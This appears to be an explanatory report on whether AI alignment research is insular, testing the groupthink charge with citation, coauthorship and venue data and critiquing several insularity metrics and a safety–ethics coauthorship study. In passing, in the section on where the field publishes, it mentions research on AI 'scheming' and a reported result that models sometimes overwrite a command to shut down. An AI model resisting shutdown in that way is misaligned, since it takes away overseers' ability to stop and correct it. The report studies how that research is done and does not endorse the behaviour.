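# Measuring insularity in AI alignment research with citation, coauthorship and venue data

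## The groupthink charge and what publication records can test

AI alignment is research that aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, though many writers use the two names interchangeably. Its modern form grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and for years most academic computer scientists dismissed it as a fringe concern. AI companies and donor-funded non-profits now do much of the work. Critics say that the people in this small field mostly read, cite and work with one another, which would make it easy for all of them to share a mistake. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can partly test that charge because papers list their authors and sources.

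### The charge as critics state it

The journalist Celia Ford made the groupthink charge in December 2025 in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. She wrote that funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and that this creates "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Her evidence is social and financial. Much of the money for AI safety non-profits comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. People move between the AI companies and the groups that evaluate those companies' models, and friends and couples work on both sides. Ford discloses that the best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

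Ford quotes at length from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that nobody intended, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, relied on striking anecdotes, and unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues fear that scheming research will repeat these mistakes. They write that the papers reporting scheming come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, and they see this as a standing risk of bias and groupthink. Ford takes her point about authorship from them, so the two texts amount to one piece of evidence on it.

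Other critics use the same word for different complaints. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a "deeply insular structure", but they measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a field "mostly talking to itself" and neglecting voters. Publication data can measure insularity in a narrower sense, as the degree to which a research community cites, works with and publishes among its own members more than a stated baseline would predict.

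### Counting the overlap

Anyone with the author lists can check the remark about overlapping authors. The reference list of *Lessons from a Chimp* allows a rough check, because it names every author for eight of the experimental papers in its review of the evidence. Those eight papers have 37 author names in total, belonging to 33 people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, is on three of the papers. Two of his colleagues are on two each, and the other thirty people appear once. Five of the eight papers share no author with any of the others.

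The overlap is slight on that count, which misses a good deal of it because the reference list leaves out many names. The papers with the most authors appear under one name and "et al.", and two reports appear only under an organisation's name. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic worked on four of the experimental papers that Summerfield and colleagues cite, but the list includes his name for only one. Initials can also overstate the overlap by making two people look like one. "R. Shah" is Rusheb Shah in one entry and Rohin Shah in two others.

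A proper check would need complete author lists and a rule for which papers count as research on scheming, set in advance by someone other than the critics. It would also need a comparison, because any narrow topic has people who write about it repeatedly. No one can tell whether the overlap here is large until someone counts how often names recur in a similar number of papers on another new topic. Author lists can't test the rest of the sentence, which is about what these authors expect from AI.

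### Where the field publishes, and what the records contain

Alignment researchers publish in several places, and each leaves a different kind of record. AI companies publish technical reports and web posts about their own models. Researchers of all kinds post preprints on arXiv, which hosts papers before or without peer review. Some papers go to the general machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, a route that takes at least about three months. Much discussion, and some original research, appears on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even professional alignment researchers must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

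Conference papers come with tidy metadata, but forum posts often have hyperlinks instead of a reference list, and some findings are published even less formally. Summerfield and colleagues could cite only a post on X for the much-discussed result that models sometimes overwrite a command to shut down. A study's choice of outlets therefore determines which part of the alignment literature it covers. Roytburg and Miller kept to twelve conferences and left preprints out. They reasoned that preprints lack peer review, that many would be counted twice, and that finding the relevant ones would mean following links from paper to paper, which would build the network structure they wanted to measure into the sample. These reasons are sound for their purpose, but the exclusion means that their results omit any paper on scheming that exists only on arXiv.

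A study can extract two kinds of link from such documents, coauthorships and citations. A coauthorship links two researchers who put their names to the same paper. It has no direction, and it usually reflects months of joint work, though on a company report with dozens of names it may reflect little more than a common employer. A citation links a document to another that it lists as a reference. This link runs one way, so one field can cite a second heavily without being cited in return. Neither kind of link implies agreement. Summerfield and colleagues cite the scheming papers to criticise them, and a citation database stores those references the same way it stores approving ones.

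Roytburg and Miller preferred coauthorship to citations because coauthorship shows collaboration most directly, while citations are noisy, reflect intellectual influence imperfectly and have a direction that complicates the analysis. But that direction is useful for testing the groupthink charge. Critics accuse alignment researchers of not listening to outsiders, and a coauthorship network (a graph with lines joining researchers who have written together) doesn't show what anybody reads.

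### Janis's conditions

"Groupthink" has a more exact meaning than its everyday use suggests. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory in 1971 to explain how capable advisers had talked themselves into disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He described a striving for agreement, in close-knit groups, that suppresses critical inquiry. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, lists the conditions that Janis thought produced it:

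- **Cohesion.** The members are close and value belonging. Janis held this to be necessary but not sufficient.
- **Structural faults.** The group is insulated from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no norm of methodical procedure, and its members share social backgrounds and ideology.
- **Situational stress.** The group faces an outside threat with little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or has recently failed, or finds the task too hard or every option morally bad.

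The groupthink model as a whole has fared poorly. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and judged their support equivocal. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in 2000 and found support for two and significant results in the opposite direction for seven.

Janis also studied small groups making urgent decisions, and he put the core of the Watergate group at five people. Roytburg and Miller's conference sample from 2020 to 2025, drawn with a broad set of keywords, contains 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety. A field that large has no single meeting or decision. Janis insisted that a few telltale signs were not enough for a diagnosis, and that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms together with the conditions and the bad decision-making.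 Publication data could establish at most that some structural conditions for groupthink are present, and they can test some of those conditions much better than others.

**Insulation** leaves the clearest trace in publication records. A community that hears little from outsiders should rarely cite them or write papers with them, and both can be counted. There is less evidence that insulation does harm than its prominence in the groupthink charge suggests. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found only one laboratory study of it. The insulated groups in that study considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also consulted experts more often than the other groups, which he did not predict. Clark McCauley's re-examination of historical decisions put insulation among the best predictors of groupthink, but it covered only eight decisions.

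**Cohesion** appears in publication records indirectly, when the same people write together repeatedly. The overlapping authorship that Summerfield and colleagues allege would be a sign of cohesion. Most of what Ford describes (shared houses, marriages, friendships across organisations) does not appear in author lists. Experiments also offer little support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink. In several of those that Esser reviews, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, and a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It did find tentative evidence that cohesion may worsen decisions when the group is large and held together by personal liking, which is close to Ford's description.

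Funding is not on Janis's list, but critics treat it as a source of both shared outlook and biased leadership. Its concentration can be measured fairly well because many papers thank their funders and large donors publish their grants. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer. These records can't be used to measure the effect of funding on anyone's conclusions.

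Publication records are weak evidence of **homogeneity** because they give an author's employer and country, and sometimes a discipline, but not what the author believes. Interviews can reveal more. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, even on basic questions such as whether a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. He concluded that the field is more split than an outsider might infer. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but citation counts would not have revealed their disagreement. Some of the same experts named "being too insular" as one of the field's mistakes, so a field can evidently be both divided and insular. It is also unclear whether homogeneity matters. McCauley thought it did, but *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996), a quantitative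 study that built on earlier work on 19 Cold War crises, found no correlation between homogeneity and faulty decision-making.

Publication records don't capture leadership style. A research field has no chairman, but everybody knows what its laboratory heads and grantmakers prefer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Publication counts could confirm the surge, but not whether researchers were following their leaders or following promising results.

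Publication records can only partly test the charge of missing procedures. They can help show whether a paper has passed peer review, but they can mislead. Summerfield and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that, as far as they could see, none of the primary articles they quoted as evidence of scheming had been peer reviewed. But one of them, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues on misleading explanations from language models, had appeared at NeurIPS; their reference list gives only its preprint. To find out whether an experiment had a proper control condition, a reader has to check the paper itself.

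**Self-censorship**, which Janis counted among the symptoms, is almost impossible to see in publication records because papers that nobody wrote have no authors or references to analyze. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that the company's review of drafts by policy, communications and legal staff affected which projects people would take on, since few want to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. **Stress** is nearly as hard to see. Many in the field believe that they have only a few years, and a study of texts could count how often they write this, but the historical studies that Esser reviews found that situational pressures did not predict groupthink.

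Leadership and procedure have the best support as causes of bad group decisions. Esser found fairly consistent laboratory evidence for leadership and some for procedure, and Schafer and Crichlow's study points to both. Publication data contain almost no information about either. They are good for detecting insulation, but there is little evidence that insulation causes bad decisions. Finding out whether closed research networks reach worse conclusions would require separate evidence.

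### Specialisation as a rival explanation

Even clear insulation in the data could arise without groupthink. Researchers cite the work that theirs builds on, and in a young specialty most of that work comes from the few groups that started it. Few people have the skills or the interest to join, so the same names recur and outside collaborators are scarce. Such a specialty would have a high within-field citation share (the percentage of its references that go to its own papers) even if all its members read widely and argued freely. Alignment researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so for much of the field's history they had little outside work on their problems to cite.

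Ford concedes that silos and gatekeeping come with expertise in any field, but writes that AI safety is "especially walled off, intentionally so". She gives no figures for any other field to support this comparison. To test it, one would want to measure AI safety and specialties of similar age and size in the same way.

Changes in citations over time could also help separate the two explanations. As universities take up alignment problems, papers in a merely specialised field should increasingly cite the new work, while those in an insulated field would keep citing one another. Missing citations may be the most telling evidence. Researchers in natural language processing, the older discipline that studies how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability engage too little with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Specialisation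 explains why a paper cites closely related work, but not why it omits an earlier paper that introduced the same method.

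## How insularity is calculated

To compare alignment with other specialties, an analyst has to reduce thousands of references or coauthorships to one number for each field. Several formulas do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. For example, suppose that one year's papers from an alignment community contain 2,000 references, of which 900 go to the community's own papers, 800 to other machine-learning papers and 300 to work in other fields.

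### References inside and outside the field

The invented community's within-field citation share is 900/2,000, or 45%. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) used this share to assess how insular natural language processing had become.

The result depends heavily on which papers count as the field's own. Wahle and colleagues counted a paper as natural language processing if it was in the ACL Anthology, an archive of that discipline's conferences. They call their share a lower bound because some of the discipline's papers appear elsewhere. An automatic classifier sorted papers into the other fields. It could put a paper in several fields, and a reference to that paper then counted once for each. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assigned each paper to a branch of AI according to the conference that published it.

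The same reference lists can produce different shares, depending on how papers are assigned to fields. Suppose that 300 of the 900 references inside the invented community go to alignment papers from NeurIPS. If papers are classified by conference, those 300 count as references to machine learning, and the share drops to 30%. If they count for both fields, each is counted twice, so the total rises to 2,300 and the share is 39%.

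In 1988 David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced the external-internal index to study ties between the units of an organisation. Its formula is (E − I)/(E + I), where E is the number of ties to outsiders and I is the number of ties inside the group. It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. The invented community scores (1,100 − 900)/2,000, or 0.10. For a single community's references, the index equals one minus twice the within-field share, so reporting both adds no information.

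The index takes no account of how many insiders and outsiders there are to choose from (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025, *Homophily in Complex Networks*), so a score of zero doesn't mean that a group is neutral between them. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) reports an index of +0.53 for a month of email among about 197,000 Microsoft employees in 88 teams, which on its own would suggest a very open company. But employees strongly favoured their teammates. On average, 9.1% of the pairs within a team had exchanged an email, against 0.2% of the pairs from different teams. Most ties were still external because employees had so many more colleagues outside their team than in it. A small research community surrounded by a large discipline can likewise favour its own papers heavily and still score above zero.

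Group sizes also limit which values the index can take. In *Introduction to social network methods*, Hanneman and Riddle analyse a small network of organisations that exchange information, with 14 ties inside its three groups and 50 between them. The index is +0.563, and the lowest value possible with those group sizes and that many ties is +0.25. They rescale the index so that its possible range runs from −1 to +1, which turns +0.563 into −0.167, and they read this as a very modest tendency toward closure. But the rescaled figure compares the network with the most extreme networks possible, not with chance. When they scattered the ties at random among the same groups, the index averaged +0.467, so the organisations had slightly more outside ties than random placement would produce, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

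All these formulas work equally well on the citations that a field receives. If outsiders cite the invented community only 100 times in the year, 900 of the 1,000 citations to its work, or 90%, come from its own members. That would be evidence that outsiders ignore the community. Only the 45% is relevant to the complaint that members ignore outside work, because it is calculated from the citations they make.

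### Field size

How often a field would cite itself by chance depends on how much it has published. If the invented community wrote 4% of the papers that its members could have cited, then 4% of randomly chosen references would go to its own papers. The observed 45% is 11.25 times that. If the community then grows to 8% of the literature and its within-field share rises to 50%, the ratio falls to 6.25. The community has become more insular as measured by the share, but less insular as measured by the ratio.

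Two other measures from the tutorial by Saxena and colleagues also give different results. Coleman's index measures how far the share has moved from the chance level toward 100%, calculated as (share − expected)/(1 − expected). The odds ratio here is how many times more likely the community is to cite a given inside paper than a given outside one.

| Measure | Community is 4% of the literature | Community is 8% of the literature | Insularity |
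|---|---|---|---|
| Within-field share | 45% | 50% | Up |
| External-internal index | 0.10 | 0.00 | Up |
| Coleman's index | 0.43 | 0.46 | Up |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 11.25 | 6.25 | Down |
| Odds ratio | 19.6 | 11.5 | Down |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The share of members' references that go to one another's work has risen to half, but there is also twice as much inside work to cite. If members still favoured inside papers by a factor of 19.6, the share would have reached 63%, so their preference for their own work has weakened. The share seems more relevant than the ratios to the charge that alignment researchers hear too little from outside, because it measures how much of what they cite comes from inside, whatever the size of the field. The ratios are better suited to testing whether researchers favour their colleagues' work more than the field's size would explain.

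Field size distorts each kind of measure differently. The observed-to-expected ratio has a ceiling that drops as the field grows. A field that cited only itself would score 25 if it made up 4% of the literature and 12.5 if it made up 8%. A long decline in the ratio may therefore reflect little besides growth. Coleman's index, by contrast, can rise through growth alone. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) tested the index on simulated networks with known preferences and found that it comes out too low for minorities and too high for majorities.

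The ratio also depends on which papers count as "citable literature", so an analyst could get a preferred result by choosing the denominator. The community might account for 4% of recent machine learning papers. If the denominator were all computer science papers, its share might be 1%, and the ratio would be 45. If it were only papers on the safety of language models, the share might be 40%, and the ratio would be about 1.1, close to the 1 expected by chance.

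Li and colleagues base their baseline on citations instead of papers. They follow a method that splits each citation into a citing half and a cited half, then rejoins the halves at random while keeping the totals fixed. The expected share is then the field's share of all citations received, which accounts for some fields producing more cited work than others. If the invented community had 4% of the papers but received 9% of the citations, its ratio would be 5 instead of 11.25. The drawback is that citations received include those the community gives itself, so heavy self-citation raises the expected share and the ratio understates insularity.

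### Diversity and prominence

A field that often cites outside work may still take most of it from one other field. Wahle and colleagues proposed the Citation Field Diversity Index to capture this. The index is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of references that go to each field. It equals the probability that two references drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second) go to different fields. For the invented community, it is 1 − (0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15²), or 0.615.

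The index runs from 0 to just under 1, and its maximum depends on the number of categories. The maximum is 0.667 with three categories, so the invented community's 0.615 is close to it, and 0.957 with the 23 fields that Wahle and colleagues use. Finer categories raise the score even if nobody changes what they cite. For example, splitting the 800 machine-learning references evenly between computer vision and the rest of machine learning would raise the invented community's score from 0.615 to 0.695.

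The formula also treats all fields alike, including the one being measured. If the community made 300 references to its own work and 900 to work elsewhere, its diversity would still be 0.615. A field that cited only psychology would score 0, as would a field that cited only itself. The index therefore measures concentration, and it can support a claim about insularity only when it is reported with the within-field share.

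Li and colleagues use Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, for the same purpose. It gives somewhat more weight to fields with small shares. More importantly, they calculate it for each paper, whereas the 0.615 above is calculated from the pooled references of a whole community. Pooling can hide a split between a closed faction and an open one. If half of the papers in a field cite only insiders and the other half cite only machine learning, the pooled references look balanced even though each paper has a diversity of zero.

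Relative citational prominence, also from Wahle and colleagues, measures whether a field cites another field more than fields do on average. It is the percentage of the field's references that go to the other field, minus the average of that percentage over all fields. If 40% of the invented community's references go to machine learning and the average field sends 5% there, the prominence of machine learning is +35 points. A field can be cited often and still have negative prominence. Psychology was the third most cited field outside computer science in the natural language processing papers, but its prominence was −5 points because other fields cite psychology more.

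The average weights all fields equally, regardless of size, so the result depends partly on which small fields are in the list. A field's score for citing itself is nearly useless without other fields' scores for comparison. Wahle and colleagues found that each of the 23 fields they studied cites itself more prominently than any of the others cites it, so a large positive score is normal.

### Self-citation

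Part of any within-field share consists of people citing their own earlier work. There are three common ways to count this, and they give different rates:

- **Author level:** the share of one person's references that go to papers by that person.
- **Team level:** the share of a paper's references that have at least one author in common with it.
- **Organisation level:** the share that have at least one author from the same employer.

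Suppose that 240 of the invented community's 2,000 references share an author with the paper that cites them, and 500 share an employer. The self-citation rate is then 12% at team level and 25% at organisation level. If all 240 references with a shared author are to the community's own papers, excluding them lowers the within-field share from 45% (900 of 2,000) to 37.5% (660 of 1,760).

The team rate tends to rise with the number of authors, because each additional author brings more earlier papers that would count as self-citations if cited. A field of five-author papers will therefore look more insular than a field of single-author papers. The organisation rate rises when one employer does much of the work on a topic. A company that published half of the useful papers on a technique could hardly write about it without citing itself. When a researcher moves to another laboratory and cites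 their own earlier papers, those citations count as self-citations at author level but, unless a former colleague has moved too, not at organisation level.

### Homophily, assortativity and modularity

Homophily applies the idea of the within-field share to people. It is the share of ties in a network, such as coauthorships, that join members of the same group. When everybody has about the same number of ties, the homophily expected by chance is the sum of the squares of each group's share of the members. For two equal groups it is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%. For an 80/20 split it is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so a homophily of 68% would be a sign of preference only in the first network.

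Separate figures for each group can mislead even more. Under random mixing in the 80/20 network, members of the majority have 80% of their ties with one another and members of the minority only 20%, so the majority looks more insular even though nobody prefers their own group. Homophily for a pair of fields, like the 83% that Roytburg and Miller report for AI safety and AI ethics, is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the level expected under random mixing.

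Assortativity builds the comparison into the formula. The physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003), defined it as:

r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σaᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all ties that join two members of group i, so Σeᵢᵢ is the homophily. aᵢ is the fraction of ties that begin in group i, and bᵢ is the fraction that end there. The two are equal in a coauthorship network because its ties have no direction. Σaᵢbᵢ is the homophily expected by chance. Assortativity is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest excess possible. A homophily of 80% gives an assortativity of 0.60 for two equal groups and 0.375 for an 80/20 split.

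In one of Newman's examples, a 1992 survey of sexual partnerships in San Francisco, about 74% of partnerships joined people of the same racial or ethnic group, compared with 31% expected by chance, giving an assortativity of 0.62. In another, the schedule of American college football games, assortativity by conference was 0.59. Teams mostly play others in their own conference, and the conferences follow geography. High assortativity shows that groups are separate, but it can arise without anyone preferring their own group.

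*Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter users, notes that assortativity and the external-internal index run in opposite directions. It also describes zero on either scale as a balance between internal and external ties, but for assortativity this is true only if chance would produce an even balance. In the 80/20 network, assortativity is zero when 68% of ties are internal, which gives an external-internal index of −0.36.

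Newman's correction for chance does not remove the effect of group size. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) simulated networks, varying the size of the minority while keeping the tendency to connect within one's group fixed. With a strong tendency (0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral), assortativity was 0.6 for equal groups and fell toward zero as the minority shrank. For a minority of 4%, the size of the invented community, their formula gives 0.13. Someone comparing a small field with a large one could easily mistake the small field's lower score for openness.

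One proposed adjustment is to divide each entry in the table of ties by the sizes of the two groups it connects before calculating the assortativity coefficient. In a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, the unadjusted coefficient for gender rose to 0.10 over the thirty years to 2010, which looks like growing separation between men and women. But the share of women almost doubled over that period, from 11% to 21%, and the adjusted coefficient stayed at about 0.15. Without this adjustment, a study of a fast-growing field such as alignment could also mistake a change in group sizes for growing insularity.

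Neither version can detect asymmetry. Karimi and Oliveira show that both coefficients are zero when a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority prefers the minority equally strongly. An alignment community that preferred its own members would therefore look perfectly mixed if outsiders equally preferred to connect with it. Separate figures for each group would show the difference.

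Modularity is the numerator of assortativity, the observed homophily minus the chance level. *Interior–Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) gives assortativity as modularity divided by 1 − Σaᵢbᵢ. Without that division, the maximum depends on the sizes of the groups. Two equal groups with no ties between them have a modularity of 0.5, but if one group has 4% of the ties and the other 96%, complete separation gives only 0.077. A low modularity is therefore not evidence that a small field is open. The maximum is much higher when there are many groups. Josephs and colleagues found a modularity of 0.64 for the 88 Microsoft teams when they weighted ties by the number of emails, although the company's external-internal index suggested openness.

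Many studies also use modularity to find groups, by searching for the division of a network that maximizes it, so the resulting groups are bound to look separate. Josephs and colleagues object to earlier studies of email that inferred teams from the messages and then examined how messages related to teams. Defining the alignment community by coauthorship and then reporting that its members mostly coauthor with one another would be equally circular.

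### Brokers between groups

A person's betweenness centrality measures how much the network depends on that person to connect others. For every pair of other people, the analyst finds the shortest chains of coauthors that connect them and calculates the fraction that pass through that person, then adds up the fractions for all pairs. If a few people have very high scores, two communities may be in contact only through them.

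Such scores are sensitive to missing data. For example, if two groups of ten researchers are linked only by an outside collaborator who has written with one member of each group, that collaborator lies on the shortest paths between all 100 cross-group pairs. If those two members have also written a paper together, the shortest paths run directly between them and the collaborator lies on none. A single paper missing from a database can therefore make someone look indispensable. Long author lists have the opposite effect, because they add direct links that bypass the intermediary.

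### Null models

For measures as complicated as betweenness, no simple sum gives the chance level. Analysts get it by simulation instead: they randomise the network many times, recalculate the measure each time, and see how often the random versions match or exceed the real value. Two methods are usual:

- **Shuffled labels.** The ties stay as they are, and the analyst deals out the group labels at random. This tests whether the groups line up with the structure of the network.
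- **Rewired ties.** People keep their labels and their number of ties, but the analyst swaps their partners. This tests whether the result follows merely from some people having more ties than others.

Roytburg and Miller used both shuffled labels and rewired ties, and their results show why the choice matters. The 1% of authors with the most ties were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled and 38.3% when the ties were rewired. Most of the concentration therefore had little to do with who worked on safety and who on ethics; a few well-connected people would dominate the paths between almost any two sets of authors in that network. The gap of five percentage points between the actual and shuffled labels was small but statistically significant, which means that it is probably not due to chance.

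Coauthorship data cause problems for both methods because a paper with ten authors creates 45 ties, one for each pair. *How international research teams respond to disruption in their mobility patterns* (2023) reports that coauthor networks typically show high clustering. Rewiring individual ties breaks up these clusters, so the real network will look unusually insular next to the random ones even if people choose their collaborators freely. A fairer test would reassign authors among papers while keeping the number of authors on each paper the same. Newman's method for estimating the uncertainty in assortativity removes one tie at a time and treats each as an independent measurement, so it will understate the uncertainty when 45 ties come from one paper.

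Labels can have a similar defect. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers. A safety paper counts toward the label of each person who wrote it, so coauthors tend to share a label automatically. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in agreement along with any real preference for one's own group, so comparing the original labels with shuffled ones cannot separate the two. Labels from another source, such as an author's employer or earlier publications, would avoid the problem.

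Neither method accounts for subject matter. Random references can go to any paper in the pool and random coauthors can come from any specialty, but nobody studying how to detect deception in language models chooses between citing a paper on that topic and one on protein folding. Nearly every specialty will look insular against such a baseline. An analyst could test whether specialisation explains the result by measuring similar specialties or by drawing the random references only from papers on the same problems. The invented community's 45% self-citation rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, because it is extreme against a random 4% but ordinary if comparable specialties also cite themselves 45% of the time.

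## Who writes papers with whom

Two studies have mapped the coauthors of AI safety papers, and their results seem to conflict. One describes safety researchers as cut off from the neighbouring field of AI ethics. The other describes a community in which chains of joint papers connect almost everyone. The studies sampled different papers and grouped people differently. Neither measured how often alignment researchers work with other machine learning researchers, which is the comparison most needed to assess the charge of groupthink.

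### The split between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four cover AI or machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check whether each was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

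Keywords alone would have produced too many false positives. In a test on 225 papers that the two researchers had sorted by hand, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. Its decisions matched one human annotator's in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113.

Roytburg and Miller used the language model to decide which papers belonged in the sample, then went back to the keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers in the sample. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation",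 so a fairness paper could be classified as mixed because its abstract mentions validation.

The coauthorship network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. Its homophily (the share of ties that join members of the same group) is 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie between the groups counts once in the overall figure but counts against both safety and ethics in the separate ones. For each tie between the groups, there are 2.77 ties within safety (2.77/3.77 = 73.5%) and 2.14 within ethics (2.14/3.14 = 68.2%), so the overall homophily is (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%.

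The separate figures better show what the divide is like for a researcher. About 27% of safety authors' ties are to ethics authors, and about 32% of ethics authors' ties are to safety authors. Under random mixing, groups with these numbers of ties would have a homophily of about 51%, so the assortativity is about 0.66. The divide on these labels is therefore substantial, with an assortativity slightly higher than the 0.62 that Newman calculated for race in San Francisco partnerships.

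### Authors who publish on both sides

The labels are the main problem. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) have mixed scores, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated them. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right. A paper counts towards the score of everyone who worked on it, so an author with a pure safety score cannot have written a paper with an author who has a pure ethics score. If the network contained only such authors, its homophily would be 100% by definition, so the 16.9% of ties that cross the divide must involve people who have published on both sides.

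The mixed authors do not seem to have formed a third group either. The calculation above uses only two kinds of author, and it also holds, to within rounding, for every other set of homophily figures in the paper. Each mixed author was most likely assigned to the side where most of their keywords fell. Anyone could check this with the public code and data.

If that explanation is correct, the 83.1% measures how often people who lean toward one field write with others who lean the same way, not whether they stay in that field. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. The share rises partly because one keyword from the other list makes an author mixed permanently. Still, by the study's own labels, just over half of repeat authors have touched on both subjects, which is hard to reconcile with a "deeply insular structure".

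A simple example shows roughly how much the labels could inflate homophily by making coauthors resemble each other. Suppose everybody writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and people get the label of the majority of their papers. If two people share only one paper, and it is about safety, each has a 75% chance of the safety label, because they get it unless both of their other papers are about ethics. The chance that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If they wrote all three papers together, their labels would always match.

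In this example, homophily is between 62.5% and 100%, depending on how stable the teams are, even though nobody prefers colleagues from their own field. Shuffling the labels would lower it to 50%, and the difference would look like a strong preference. Some of the gap between 83.1% and 51% in the real network must arise the same way, but the published figures don't show how much.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Homophily in that network is lower, at 71.2% overall, 61.6% for ethics and only 46.5% for safety, so more than half of the ties from safety papers lead to ethics papers. Calculated as before, the assortativity is about 0.40.

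They attribute the difference to a small number of "bridge" authors whose work makes the literature look more integrated than the people are. They may be right, because prolific authors have a disproportionate effect on a network of papers. An author with ten safety papers and ten ethics papers creates 100 ties between the fields and only 90 within them. But the network of papers also has an advantage over the network of authors, because it doesn't need to assign a person who works on both subjects to one side.

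### How much depends on a few brokers

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. As the previous section explained, the dominance of the top 1% of authors has little to do with the split between safety and ethics. The same is true of the 5% of authors with the most ties, who are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, against 86.4% with shuffled labels. (The abstract credits more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results give this figure for authors.)

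To test for fragility, they removed the best-connected authors in steps and recalculated the share of paths that pass through the top authors. These are the results for the top 5%:

| Authors removed | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

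For the top 5%, the share fell by 37 percentage points in the actual network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. This is the opposite of the paper's claim that connectivity falls much faster in the actual network than in the random versions.

Their most dramatic result is that the share of paths through the top 1% drops to 0.0% after they remove 100 authors. But it also drops to 0.0% in both random versions. The top 1% of this network is about 46 people. If Roytburg and Miller listed the top authors before removing anyone, the share is zero simply because all 46 are gone. Safety and ethics researchers could still reach one another through other people. A better test of fragility would count how many pairs of researchers lose their connection.

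Removing 400 of the best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties between the fields falls from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected authors evidently have more than their share of those ties. They also tend to have more papers, and so more chances to write one in the other field.

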